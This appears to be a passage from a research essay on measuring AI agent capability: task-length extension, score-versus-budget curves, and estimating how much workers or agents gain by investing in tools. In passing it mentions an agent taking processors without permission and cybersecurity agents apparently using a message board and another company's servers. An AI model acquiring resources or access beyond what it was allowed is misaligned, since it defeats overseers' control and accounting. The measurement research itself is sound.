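Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two controlled ways. Depth extension inserts steps that agents cannot skip, such as extra permission checks on a computer, and breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. In more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude models, planning mistakes and memory lapses came to dominate the failures as tasks grew. The number of steps that agents could manage varied by field. A simulated robot that reliably moved one coloured cube could fail completely when a task required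 three moves in a row, while agents on websites could remain reliable over a similar number of steps.

Breadth extension comes close to measuring accumulation, but the formula behind it excludes the most interesting result. For a combination of k tasks, it gives the number of necessary actions as

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_k + ε

where ε is the extra effort of handling several goals at once and is never below zero. The whole therefore always takes at least as much work as its parts. That is reasonable for tasks with nothing in common. But the baseliner who spent nine hours learning a program could fix ten bugs in 19 hours, whereas ten newcomers fixing one bug each would need 100 hours between them. Measured in hours, ε would be −81. If a benchmark allowed negative values, ε would show how much of the work on one task carried over to the others.

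Researchers could use the same method to test a single task by timing people on a larger version. Doubling the number of steps in Task A doubles its time from 24 hours to 48. Doubling the output that Task B requires raises the best time from about 24 hours to only 31, because the worker's investment helps produce the extra units too.

### Scores at different budgets

Another direct measure is a curve that shows the score a worker reaches with each amount of time or money. METR's time horizon uses only one point on the human curve for each task, the time people need to reach a set standard. METR's July review of ways to measure capability (2026) describes several measures that use more of the curve, for both people and agents.

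RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, is an early example. METR's review cites it as a case where agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because agents' scores level off sooner. According to the review, this pattern holds for most tasks today but could change.

The slope of an agent's curve shows how much it would gain from more of a resource. If the score has stopped rising, more computing power won't help the agent on that task, even if the task takes a person a month, but if the score is still rising, more could help even on a short task. AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. More tries clearly helped, though the last doubling of its score took about a thousand times as many.

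METR's November 2026 study compares two such curves for a research task. People worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Because METR assigned the models at random and kept the task the same, the difference is a fairly direct estimate of how much one resource, a better assistant, helps on one task.

Curves can also reveal investment, but only if workers know their budget in advance. METR notes in its review that someone who expects to work for a week will use a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day, and recommends telling both people and agents their budget. The size of this effect in practice is unclear, but in Task B it is very large. The table shows the most a worker can finish within each budget if they know it from the start.

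| Budget | Task A, steps finished | Task B, units finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 8 | 8 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 18 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 41 |

The worker in Task B should start producing at once if given eight hours, but should spend the first 14 hours improving the software if given 24. Someone who stopped the worker with the 24-hour budget after eight hours would find no finished units and might conclude that the worker was making no progress. A curve based on progress within one long run would therefore make workers who invest their time well look unproductive. Researchers need separate runs for each budget, which multiplies the number of runs.

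The shape of a curve can mislead in other ways. A program may pass no tests until its last part is in place, so its score jumps late even without any investment. On optimisation tasks, improvements get harder to find, which can hide the benefit of a good tool. METR's review also recommends counting everything the worker uses, including the cost of running experiments. An agent that took processors without permission would look unusually efficient if nobody counted them in its budget.

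### Timing a task with fixed and growing means

A more decisive experiment would time the same task under two conditions. In one, workers can use only the means they start with, while in the other they can build up more. If researchers randomly assign workers to the conditions, the average time in the fixed condition divided by the average in the free one estimates the speed-up from investment. This ratio should be near 1 for Task A and near 1.7 for Task B.

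Giving people the means at the start would test something different. A worker in Task B who received software that already made four units an hour would finish in ten hours instead of 40. Counting the 13.9 hours spent improving the software removes most of that advantage.

The experiment can underestimate the opportunity, because workers in the free condition may not notice a worthwhile investment. It also suits tools, money, machines and access better than knowledge, because nobody can stop people from learning while they work. In programming, even a rule against writing tools can be hard to apply, since the finished product may itself be a tool. Researchers would have to name each means they held fixed and report a separate figure for it.

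It would also be expensive. Suppose a task takes about 40 hours, half of all attempts succeed, and the researchers want three successes in each of two conditions. They would need about 12 attempts, or up to 480 hours of work. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used for a software engineer, one task would cost nearly $69,000.

Testing agents would usually cost much less than testing people, and results from people can't tell us how agents would do. Researchers could run an agent on a task with a fixed allowance of computing power, then let it spend part of its time earning a larger allowance. They could also vary whether it may start copies of itself. A task might have a speed-up of 1 for a person working alone and 3 for an agent that can recruit helpers.

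### What a benchmark could report

A benchmark could publish these figures for Tasks A and B alongside the human completion time. The table assumes that a worker takes ten actions an hour and that B's units don't depend on one another.

| Measure | Task A | Task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human completion time | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Smallest number of actions | 240 | About 240 |
| Steps that must happen in order | 24 | 1, if the worker doesn't invest |
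| Time for a version twice as large | 48 hours | 31 hours |
| Time with means held fixed | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| Speed-up from investment | 1 | 1.7 |
| What the worker can improve | Nothing useful | The production software |

Like human time, the smallest number of actions does not distinguish the tasks, because both are calculated as if the worker had already found the best plan. Sequential depth does distinguish them, but it would not distinguish Task A from the tool-friendly chain in Task C. Only the last four rows are directly relevant to accumulation.

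The entry for what a worker can improve would have to describe the environment as well as the instructions, since locking the software in Task B would remove the opportunity. Designers also can't list means they haven't thought of. A table for OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks would probably have left out the message board and the other company's servers that its agents used.

METR could begin with estimates, since it already relies on them for most of its longest tasks. Experts could also estimate how long each task would take someone who was not allowed to write reusable tools or get more computing power. These estimates would be too rough to distinguish a speed-up of 1 from one of 1.2, but they could identify tasks where the speed-up is likely to be 3 or more. METR could then pay people to attempt those tasks with and without those restrictions.
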